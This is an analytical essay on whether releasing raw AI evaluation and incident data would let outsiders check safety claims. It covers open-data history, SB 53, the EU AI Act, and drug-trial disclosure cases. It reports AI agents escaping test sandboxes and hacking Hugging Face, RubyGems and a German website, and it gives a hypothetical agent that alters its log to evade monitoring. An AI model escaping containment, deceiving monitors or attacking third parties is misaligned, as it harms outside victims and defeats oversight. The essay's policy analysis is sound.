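# "Raw Data Now" for AI developers: can outsiders check safety claims from released evaluation and incident data?

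## What "Raw Data Now" asked for, and what raw data an AI developer holds

"Raw data now" is a slogan of the open-data movement, a loose alliance of programmers, researchers and campaigners who want governments to publish their records in a form computers can process. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, made the slogan famous in 2009. Raw data here means records in their original form, before anyone has selected, averaged or summarised them.

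AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold comparable records. They run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, and they log some of what goes wrong once people use their models. The public mostly sees the companies' own summaries. If a law required developers to publish the underlying records, independent researchers might be able to check the safety claims in those summaries, much as the open-data campaigners hoped citizens would check governments' claims. Whether that hope applies to AI depends on what the campaigners wanted, and they wanted two things.

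### From a blog post to a chant

In November 2007, Rufus Pollock, founder of the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, published *Give Us the Data Raw, and Give it to Us Now*. He complained that data projects spent money on attractive websites that they could have spent on releasing the data. The interfaces looked dated within a few years, unlike plain text files, and often limited what visitors could extract. On the United Nations site for the Millennium Development Goals, for example, clever scripting made it hard to download everything. Worst of all, the data had to wait until the interface was ready. Pollock's proposed answer to officials who said they needed to clean up the data first was "No, we want the data raw, and we want the data now". In the comments, he agreed with a reader that a front end can also serve as deliberate obstruction.

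Berners-Lee took up the phrase on 4 February 2009 in a talk at the TED conference in Long Beach, California. The slide list, *Linked Data* (Berners-Lee, 2009), includes a slide headed "Raw Data Now!", and according to a comment under Zuckerman's (2009) same-day account, Berners-Lee credited Pollock as the source. According to the transcript of the talk, *The next Web of open, linked data*, he told the audience that officials tended to hold on to a database until they had built a beautiful website for it. He called this "database hugging", a term he had from the statistician Hans Rosling. He then had the audience chant "raw data now".

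Most of the talk was about linked data, a way of publishing that lets computers follow connections from one dataset to another. His best example came from Alzheimer's research. A scientist who typed a question about proteins and a type of brain cell into Google got 223,000 hits and no answer. The same question in linked databases returned 32 hits, each a protein with the right properties.

In June, Berners-Lee (2009) gave officials practical advice in *Putting Government Data online*. He wanted them to publish raw data as soon as possible, preferably as linked data, then connect it to other sources, and build attractive interfaces last, if outsiders had not already done so. He advised departments not to disturb their existing systems or the people who ran them. He did not suggest that all data should be public, a limit the chant leaves out, and he expected that systems holding personal information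 would not be among the first chosen.

### Reuse and accountability

The June note lists three purposes: accountability, valuable information about the world, and a more efficient government and economy. The last two both mean, roughly, that other people can do something useful with the data. The note gives the example of a transport department that publishes road accident data and a cycling site that picks out the bicycle accidents and maps them with routes, hills and shops. In the TED talk, Berners-Lee gave transparency half a sentence, then moved on to companies that could use government data and children who could do their homework with it.

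Accountability is a different aim and is harder to meet. A cycling map is still useful if a few accidents are missing, but someone checking whether the transport department is hiding accidents needs those missing records, which the department has a motive to withhold. The Open Data Barometer, the World Wide Web Foundation's survey of open-data policies, reported that governments continued to avoid publishing the data that would do most for accountability. Even a large number of successful apps is therefore weak evidence that releasing data lets anyone check an official claim.

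*Raw data, now!*, a later article by Berners-Lee, gives a better example. An aid-funded programme in southern Africa collected the prices that governments there paid for medicines, and found that some paid up to 25 times more than others for the same drug. The governments then used the figures to press manufacturers for lower prices. The check worked, but it was hardly a case of raw release. The programme's staff had to gather the numbers painstakingly with help from insiders in health ministries, and the people who received them had bargaining power.

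The open-data advocate Jeni Tennison (2009) argued that people need raw data to double-check every other interface to that data. Berners-Lee did not spell out this argument at length in these pieces, but the steps are easy to fill in. An institution makes a claim about its own work, such as that waiting times fell, based on records it holds. To get from the records to the claim, its staff decide what to count, which periods to compare and what to leave out. Readers need the records to tell how much the claim depends on those decisions, because they can then decide differently and see whether it still holds. If it doesn't, they can tell somebody with power over the institution. Staff who expect such checks will probably take more care to begin with.

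The argument can break down at several of these points, and for release to allow a real check, five conditions have to hold.

1. The record exists. Somebody must have written down what happened and kept it. Government departments mostly pass, because they run on their databases, whereas a company can finish a test, note the average and delete the rest.
2. The record is complete. A holder who may choose which rows to release can get almost any result out of honest data. Outsiders need all of it, or else a reliable account of what is missing and why.
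3. Outsiders can interpret it. A column of codes without a key supports no recalculation. The holder has to publish the key as well, along with the circumstances in which staff collected the data.
4. Publishing it is tolerably safe. Publication to everyone includes publication to people with bad intentions, and nobody can take it back afterwards. Berners-Lee conceded the point for personal data, and AI records raise further hazards.
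5. Someone can act on the result. A researcher who finds an error needs an audience that can make the holder respond, such as a regulator, a court, customers or voters. The medicine prices mattered because health ministries could negotiate.

Early campaigners had more trouble with interpretation than they expected. *Opening Up Government Data* (Jonathan Gray, 2009) reported that Pollock's rules for government data included not worrying about formats so long as the data were raw. But a Cambridge chemist who signed himself PMR (2007) had already written a sympathetic reply to Pollock's original post. His group was trying to hand over perhaps five million files, and it was taking longer than planned because the data made sense only together with the scripts and habits of the people who had built the collection. "There is actually no raw data", he wrote, only chunks of data mixed with descriptions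 that are often implicit.

Finnish IT managers made the same objection to Poikola (2010), who wrote to a mailing list for advice. They told him that database tables would be useless to developers without their context, and that a properly harmonised system would take years. They had a point, although officials have an obvious interest in making this argument. A message from Gray in the same thread contains a sample weather record consisting of a long number for the date and the entry "type 0". Without a key, nobody could guess that the record meant cloudy at ten in the morning.

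### When the holder is a company

Berners-Lee's simplest argument in 2009 was that taxpayers had already paid for the data. He added that "it's enterprises as well", but gave no reason why a company should owe anyone its records. TED's summary, on the page for *The year open data went worldwide* (Berners-Lee, 2010), names governments, scientists and institutions as the people he was addressing. ITPro's *UK government data is most open, according to Sir Tim Berners-Lee* reports that a few years later he also called on "governments and companies" to publish contentious datasets that could dramatically improve people's lives. This argument appeals to the benefit of publishing, and a company can reply that giving away much of its other property would benefit people too.

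Risk to others is a stronger basis for a claim to the records. If a model helps someone make a poison, or breaks into a stranger's computer, the victims may never have used the product or accepted its terms. They have a claim to know whether the company's assurances are true, whoever paid for the tests. This claim is narrower than the taxpayer's because it covers only the records that bear on the danger, and it may not require publication. People exposed to a risk can ask that a competent person check it, rather than ask for a copy of the data as a taxpayer could. A few selected outsiders with access to the records might do the check, or a government that receives confidential reports might. An argument for publication, selected access or confidential reporting does not automatically support the other two.

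The data are also awkward because they describe a product that changes. Unlike last year's road accident figures, which stay true, test results apply only to one version of a model with one set of instructions and filters, and the company may change any of these next week.

The software used to run a test can change the same model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project to put evaluation results into one common format, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, whose reported scores on the same exam include both 63.7 and 48.8 because different software ran the test. In the project's collection of more than 200,000 results, 98% of the entries do not identify the service on which the model was running. Outsiders would often have no way to find out whether a published result applies to the model on sale today.

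Competitors can also read any data a developer makes public. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what their outside evaluators may publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Companies have reason to overstate this worry, but it has some basis. If records are detailed enough for a researcher to redo a test, a competitor can often learn from them how the company tests, and perhaps something about how its model works.

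Berners-Lee himself does not seem to have asked AI developers for their evaluation or incident records in any speech or article. The closest thing is the Contract for the Web (2019), a set of principles he backed, under which companies are to report regularly on how they assess and address the risks their technologies create. Such reports are summaries, whereas "raw data now" was a call for the underlying data.

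The idea of applying "Raw Data Now" to AI test results and incidents came from other people, and Berners-Lee has asked for other things on AI. He wants an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory where he invented the web, in which leading researchers would work together on AI safety (*Tim Berners-Lee on why we shouldn't be afraid of AI*). His 2025 essay *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* calls for a similar not-for-profit body for AI research. In a June 2026 interview, published by New Vision as *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web*, he favoured regulation and spoke mainly about people's control over their own data. The Open Data Institute, which he co-founded, has also taken up openness about AI, but its policy work has concentrated on the data that developers use to train their models.

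### What a developer holds

A developer's most heavily summarised record is the system card, which describes the developer's tests of a model at release. It contains the developer's conclusions and selected average scores, one per test. Outsiders can use these scores to compare models if the test conditions match, but for little else.

Putting the same averages into a spreadsheet would add no information. US agencies were doing this in 2009, and the eagereyes post *Data Is A Dish Best Served Raw* complains that an Excel file is pointless if it holds the exact numbers already in the report.

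The level below averages is item-level data, which has one row per test question or task, with the model's answer and its score. This is the first level at which anyone can recalculate a result. According to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every run of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) already produces these rows, and evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average. The paper comes with a public archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models, assembled to show that release is feasible. Collecting and storing the rows is therefore no great obstacle for ordinary question-and-answer tests, and developers who don't publish them either do so out of habit or have a reason not to publish.

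A row may not hold enough detail when the model acts as an agent, running programs or browsing the web over many steps. An outsider then needs the transcript, the full record of one run, including its prompts, outputs and tool actions. Only the transcript shows whether the model solved a task, found the answer by accident or cheated. It may include the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, which companies often hide from users. A researcher might find a passage there in which the model identifies the situation as a test.

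Evaluations happen before or alongside real use. From real use, the developer has incident logs, which are machine records of harmful or dangerous events, and staff may write short incident reports from them. The developer also has its users' conversations, at least for as long as it stores them. These are the least summarised and most private records, and the only source for some important numbers. One is the denominator, the total amount of use, without which no one can turn a count of incidents into a rate. Forty dangerous answers in a month is one in 250 if there were ten thousand conversations, but one in 250 million if there were ten billion.

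### One row behind a 98% refusal rate

Suppose a company states in a system card that its model refused 98% of 500 harmful requests. That makes 490 refusals and 10 failures. The example is invented, but the fields below are of the kind that the format of Batzner and colleagues can hold. One row might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | 217 of 500 |
| Model | Exact version and date of the test |
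| Conditions | Instructions given to the model, safety filters on or off, randomness setting |
| Request | A self-described chemistry student asks how to make a toxic gas from household products |
| Attempt | 1 of 1 |
| Chain of thought | The model's reasoning before it answered, if the company kept it |
| Answer | An apology, followed by the names of two products and how to combine them |
| Grader | Another AI model, with the instructions it worked from |
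| Score | Refused |

The score is wrong. The grader apparently counted the apology as a refusal, but anyone who reads the answer can see that the model complied. If outsiders reread all 490 supposed refusals and found 25 like this one, the refusal rate would drop to 93% and the number of failures would rise from 10 to 35.

Blank answers can also distort grading. Batzner and colleagues compared official results for one reasoning test with their own reruns. They found that the official answers from the Pythia family of models were blank and had scored zero, while the reruns produced real answers and low scores above zero. In a test of refusals, a careless grader might count a blank answer as a success.

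The request column would also show whether the questions were too easy. Perhaps 400 of the 500 were blunt demands that any current model refuses, and the other 100 were disguised, like the chemistry student's. If all 10 failures were among the disguised requests, the model failed a tenth of the requests that really tested it, and the 98% average, though correct, is close to useless. Outdated safety tests do stay in use. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test for offensive output, could no longer separate several versions of GPT, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recounts, but researchers were still using it after 2024.

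A model's answers vary from one try to the next, and a person who wants the toxic gas can ask again. If each of the 500 requests has a 2% chance of getting through on each try, independently of earlier tries, someone who asks 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding. If instead 10 particular requests always get through and the other 490 never do, asking again gains nothing, and the company could concentrate on the 10. Testing each request once would give a refusal rate of about 98% in either case. If the released rows recorded twenty attempts per request, readers could quickly tell the two situations apart. They could also see whether the company had run the test several times and reported the best run.

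A researcher cannot tell from the rows whether the company tried only 500 requests. If it tried 800 and released the 500 that made the model look best, each published row could be accurate and the 98% still misleading. To find out, the researcher would need another record, such as a test plan the company filed beforehand or a log it could not edit.

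## What laws and company practice now put in public view

The main AI safety laws in the United States and the European Union require developers to publish plans and summaries, but none requires them to publish individual test results or transcripts. Most of the other information developers must report goes to a government office in confidence, so these laws give citizens little they can use to check a safety claim.

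California's law deserves the closest reading because New York and Illinois have built on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations ("frontier developers") and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

### What SB 53 makes developers publish

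A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous and how it uses outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Much of this report is basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The hypothetical 98% refusal rate from the previous section would count as a summary of results if the developer had used that test to assess a catastrophic risk.

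The law sets no minimum for testing. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess such risks. A company that does little testing can therefore comply by publishing a short summary of it.

"Catastrophic" also has a narrow meaning. It refers to a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The harm must result from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model that gives dangerous medical advice to one user at a time falls outside the definition, however many users it has.

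Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, but no official has to approve it. They must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule does not cover the test records behind the published document, so the first of the five conditions, that the record exists, still depends on the company.

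The provision that most helps outside checkers bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks this ban or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But only the state's Attorney General can sue, and statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A researcher who suspects a summary is false would have to persuade the Attorney General without having seen the data.

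The public learns even less about risks from models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summaries are confidential, and officials may read them only if they have a specific need to know.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 also makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. The term covers four kinds of event:

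1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, actually causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

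The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The report has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to.

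### A break-out in which nobody is hurt

Suppose a large developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. On 2 March the model, running as an agent, finds a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. It reaches the internet and copies a database from a small company unconnected to the test. The developer's staff find out on 5 March. Nobody is hurt, and the company spends $200,000 on repairs.

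The first and third categories require an injury, so they don't apply. The second would require 5,000 times as much damage. That leaves deception, which applies only if every part of its definition is met.

The agent may not have deceived anybody if it only escaped through a hole in the sandbox, but it probably did if it also altered its activity log. The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and a hacking test is not obviously one. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exception more broadly, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running when its agents broke out in July 2026.

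The last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the same definition to the July incident and find it unclear at every step. They point out that almost any gain in a model's abilities increases the possible damage, and that a break-in with limited losses is far from mass injury. They also object that SB 53 makes the developer judge how serious an event was before it has to report, even though incident reports are supposed to produce the information needed for that judgment.

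So the developer in the example can probably stay silent and defend that decision, and no one else has the logs that could prove the decision wrong.

Suppose its lawyers are cautious and file anyway. The deadline is 20 March, and a complete report could look like this:

| Field | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Date | 2 March |
| Why the incident qualifies | The model altered its activity log to avoid monitoring, in a way that may indicate increased catastrophic risk |
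| Short and plain statement | During an internal security evaluation, a model gained internet access and entered a third party's system. We have contained the incident and told the third party |
| Internal use | Yes |

The state would not learn from this what the flaw was, how the staff noticed it, or whether the agent had tried the same thing before. It also could not calculate how often the behavior occurred in testing, because the developer does not have to state how many test runs it made.

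*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies disclose evidence and government bodies check their claims. The four fields give officials very little to check. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, pointed out in its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the logs or a follow-up report. The Attorney General has general investigative powers, but these do not come from the reporting system.

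The public would see less than the state, because incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which people can normally ask for government documents. The legislature said that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unrepaired flaw secret for some weeks, but the exemption has no end date.

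The remaining source is a yearly report by the Office of Emergency Services, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the Legislature as the recipient and has a column for a web link, so the public will presumably be able to read the reports. The break-out might appear in the report as one incident involving internal use, but it would not appear if the developer decided that it didn't qualify.

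Members of the public may also file incident reports, but the office is not required to review them. The small company could file one or tell the press.

### Whether OpenAI reported its July incident

The real case went much the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. At a state hearing on 10 August, a senior official of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later told the site that SB 53 was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is hard to regard this hack as minor, but the office's general point is reasonable, because an office that receives every minor security fault may overlook the serious ones.

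It is unclear whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway, and the records exemption prevents citizens from finding out by requesting a copy. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name California.

OpenAI did disclose the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on that episode, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

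In a third case, news broke in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website, also in May. A spokesperson then said the Commission had received an incident report from the company. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes him but does not make clear whether that report concerned the website or the Hugging Face hack.

### New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington

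New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites such deadlines as one way AI laws differ. The difference hardly matters to an outside researcher, because New York also exempts the reports from its public records law, and its first yearly report comes only in 2028. Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the shorter deadline would not have applied to the break-out in the example either.

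Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. An auditor might well read transcripts and recalculate results. This would give the public a professional's opinion of the records, which may be quite useful, but not access to the records themselves.

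The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The duty to document improves on SB 53 because it makes the developer create a record of the incident. The Commission has published a template for the reports, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

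The weak point is again the definition. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As Herbosch explains, legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a stolen database might not count. To address this gap, the Commission's guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches. So does the code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, but neither document binds a court.

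It is also unclear how far the Act covers models never put on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face hack was internal. Herbosch argues that the incident came under the Act more naturally through GPT-5.6 Sol, a second model involved, which OpenAI released to the public during the incident. An identical hack by internal models alone might have gone unreported. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by mid-October the AI Office was looking into the conduct of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

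The EU asks companies to publish about as much as California does. The Act protects the confidentiality of what companies submit, and the code has its signatories publish summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the largest risks. The full model report, which goes to the AI Office, should also contain some raw data, in the form of a few randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. An official with enough samples could find the wrongly scored refusal from the previous section, but someone reading only the published summary could not.

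The United States has no comparable federal statute. Instead, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump in September 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These arrangements again let selected people look inside the company, and the reported terms include no promise to publish test data.

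### What the proposed amendments would add

California may soon require more. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop new AI safety rules. Two months later, his administration published recommendations, which are not yet law. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

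*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the recommendations, cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If developers and officials judge the other incidents as they judged the Hugging Face hack, the state's first yearly report could leave out nearly all of them.

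OpenAI also wants SB 53 changed. In August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, although it had opposed an earlier, stricter bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the request concerned conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the break-out in the example, but not obviously an agent that escaped its sandbox and did nothing further.

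LawAI proposes a broader definition, under which developers would have to report any theft of weights, escape from controls or autonomous cyberattack, whether or not it did harm. They would no longer need to decide whether the event demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. They would also have to preserve the evidence for five years, and the state could compel records and testimony and examine the systems with the help of outside experts.

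This would make claims much easier to check, because the record would exist and somebody outside the company could demand all of it. The public still wouldn't see the logs. LawAI would have California publish anonymised findings and share fuller reports confidentially with other governments. The proposals now under discussion would mostly give officials and auditors better access, and they don't include releasing the underlying data to the public, which is what "raw data now" originally meant.

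### What companies publish without a legal duty

Because the law requires so little, most of what the public knows depends on what companies choose to release. Many release nothing about safety. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, counted 857 releases of Chinese models and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The count weights minor variants and flagship models equally, so the share may be higher among the models that matter most. But even for the 31, an outsider could not assume that the underlying rows were available, because published results are normally averages.

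Western developers publish more, but their commitments can change. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, assesses nine leading companies in its regular AI Safety Index. According to KQED, the latest edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models crossed certain risk thresholds. A company can revise a voluntary promise to publish data just as easily.

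Voluntary disclosure of incidents is patchy too. When OpenAI described the Hugging Face hack in July, it and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly admitted a failure to contain a model. Meta disclosed one some days later. KQED rightly warns that silence from the others does not show that nothing happened. Outsiders cannot tell whether those companies had no escapes, failed to notice them or decided not to mention them. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they admit would penalise the candid ones. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that, as long as reporting is voluntary, a company that offers information invites more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

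Even a company that discloses a good deal may leave things out. OpenAI described the July hack in public, but the public learned of the German website takeover from Reuters. Hugging Face, the victim of the July hack, disclosed it first, announcing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken in. OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. When a model attacks somebody else's computers, the victim holds some of the evidence, and Hugging Face's own records showed more than 17,000 automated actions. California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, but no equivalent rule covers the developer whose model caused the breach.

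Outside researchers assembled the large public archive of test answers that came with the position paper on item-level data described in the previous section. Developers themselves have mostly offered narrative accounts in 2026, or access for people they select. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigate the July hack within limits it had agreed with them. Members of Congress who asked OpenAI for key records had little success, according to Mission Local.

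## What mandated release achieved in medicine, transport and social media

No law yet requires AI developers to publish their test records, so the best evidence on what publication would achieve comes from industries where outsiders have obtained company data. Drug companies, carmakers and Facebook have handed over records that bear on the safety or effects of their products, though seldom because a statute required them to publish. Some records came out through a court settlement or a freedom-of-information request, others through a regulator's order, and Facebook released its dataset voluntarily.

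### Four years to check Tamiflu

Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), an antiviral drug from the Swiss company Roche. The US health department said the drug would cut hospital admissions and save lives. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, said it would make complications less likely. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traced most of these claims to a single 2003 article that pooled ten of Roche's trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the same trials did not show fewer complications. It made Roche say so on the label, but it never challenged the agencies that said the opposite.

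Doshi and his co-authors were reviewing the drug for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who assess medical evidence. They wanted Roche's clinical study reports, the documents a company writes about each trial for regulators. A report can run to thousands of pages and contains the protocol (the trial plan, which the company fixes in advance), the analysis plan and detailed tables of results. Journal articles leave much of this out. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a comparison of the documents behind 16 German drug assessments. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items needed to judge a trial, compared with 46% for journal articles.

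Roche first refused in October 2009, saying another group was already doing a similar analysis. In December it promised the full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", then sent about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total. It complained that the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have barred them from even mentioning its existence. Later it told them they had all the detail they needed, and that weighing benefits against risks was a job for regulators. But the EMA did not hold full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

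In 2011, the EMA released tens of thousands more pages in response to a freedom-of-information request. The set was still incomplete, but it showed the team how many trials Roche had run, and that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published articles reported none.

By 2014 the team had 107 study reports on Tamiflu and zanamivir, a similar drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analysed 46 trials with about 24,000 participants. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and had no significant effect on hospital admissions. For every 22 adults who took it as a treatment, one extra person vomited.

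Tamiflu's measured effect on pneumonia depended on how the trials recorded cases. Unverified cases fell by one percentage point, but the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form showed no significant effect. No trial defined pneumonia. More disclosure could not have settled the question, because Roche's investigators had not collected the necessary data.

The release also didn't end the argument over the drug. A rival analysis, summarised in the NHS's *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, found a benefit of 25.2 hours among patients who turned out to have influenza and 17.8 hours among everyone treated. Chest complications that needed antibiotics fell by about three percentage points across the whole group. *WHO downgrades status of oseltamivir* gives the critics' main objection to the Cochrane review, which is that an antiviral can't help people who have some other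 infection, so counting them hides its benefit. But a doctor who prescribes before a test result comes back may want the figure for everyone.

For that whole group, the two analyses differ by only an hour. The two sides still disagree about whom to count and what qualifies as a complication, but readers can follow the dispute because both have stated their choices. That is an improvement on 2009, when governments were buying the drug on the strength of one article, but it took more than four years and came too late for the pandemic.

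### Study 329, from the article to the patients' forms

In 2001 a psychiatric journal published a paper that described the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) as "generally well tolerated and effective" in adolescents. The paper reported a trial called Study 329, run by the drug's manufacturer, SmithKline Beecham, which later became GSK. The trial randomly assigned 275 depressed adolescents to take paroxetine, imipramine (an older drug) or a placebo for eight weeks.

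An FDA officer who reviewed the trial in 2002 considered it a failure because neither drug had done significantly better than the placebo. That same year, American doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to the New York attorney general's figures cited in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015). The regulator had the results and read them correctly, as it had with Tamiflu, but the company's claim still shaped what doctors did. This is a reason to doubt that confidential reports to a government can replace publication.

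In 2013 independent researchers asked GSK to correct the article. GSK stood by it, so the researchers reanalysed the trial. They worked from the clinical study report, which GSK had put on its website, and the case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) found that paroxetine was neither effective nor safe for these patients.

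The reanalysts needed only GSK's study report and the protocol to check effectiveness. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on the placebo. The difference was 1.6 points, and the protocol had set four as the smallest that would matter to patients. Differences as large as those among the three groups would occur by chance about one time in five even if neither drug worked. GSK's report contained the same numbers. The article looked positive because it reported four other outcomes as significant, none of which was in the protocol. In its report, GSK attributed these outcomes to an analysis plan from shortly before it learned which patients had taken which drug. The reanalysts repeatedly asked for that plan and never received it.

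Harm was much harder to check. The company had coded most suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". The journal article grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in all three groups, and left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients. The reanalysts went back to the doctors' original words and recoded them without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs. The number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour changed as follows:

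| Source of the count | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The total number of adverse events on paroxetine was 265 in the article, 338 in the company's report and 481 in the reanalysis. The patients' forms contained another 23 that nobody had copied into the report's listings. In AI, a system card corresponds to the article and transcripts to the patients' forms. If a company has put failures under a harmless label, even a complete table of its totals won't reveal them.

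The reanalysts had to make judgments too. They acknowledge that their figures would change if they had handled three ambiguous patients differently, or the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs. Two of them had also done paid expert work in lawsuits over paroxetine. They dealt with both problems sensibly, by publishing their working notes and data so that a sceptic could redo the counts.

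The reanalysis took a great deal of work, partly because of how GSK gave access. The forms ran to about 77,000 pages, which the team could view only one at a time through a remote desktop, without printing or annotating them. Reading a third of the forms took about a thousand hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work for one person. At least 1,000 pages were missing from that third, and the team never got to the rest. David Healy, one of the reanalysts, wrote on his blog that it took years to obtain the data, months to analyse them and another year to get the article published.

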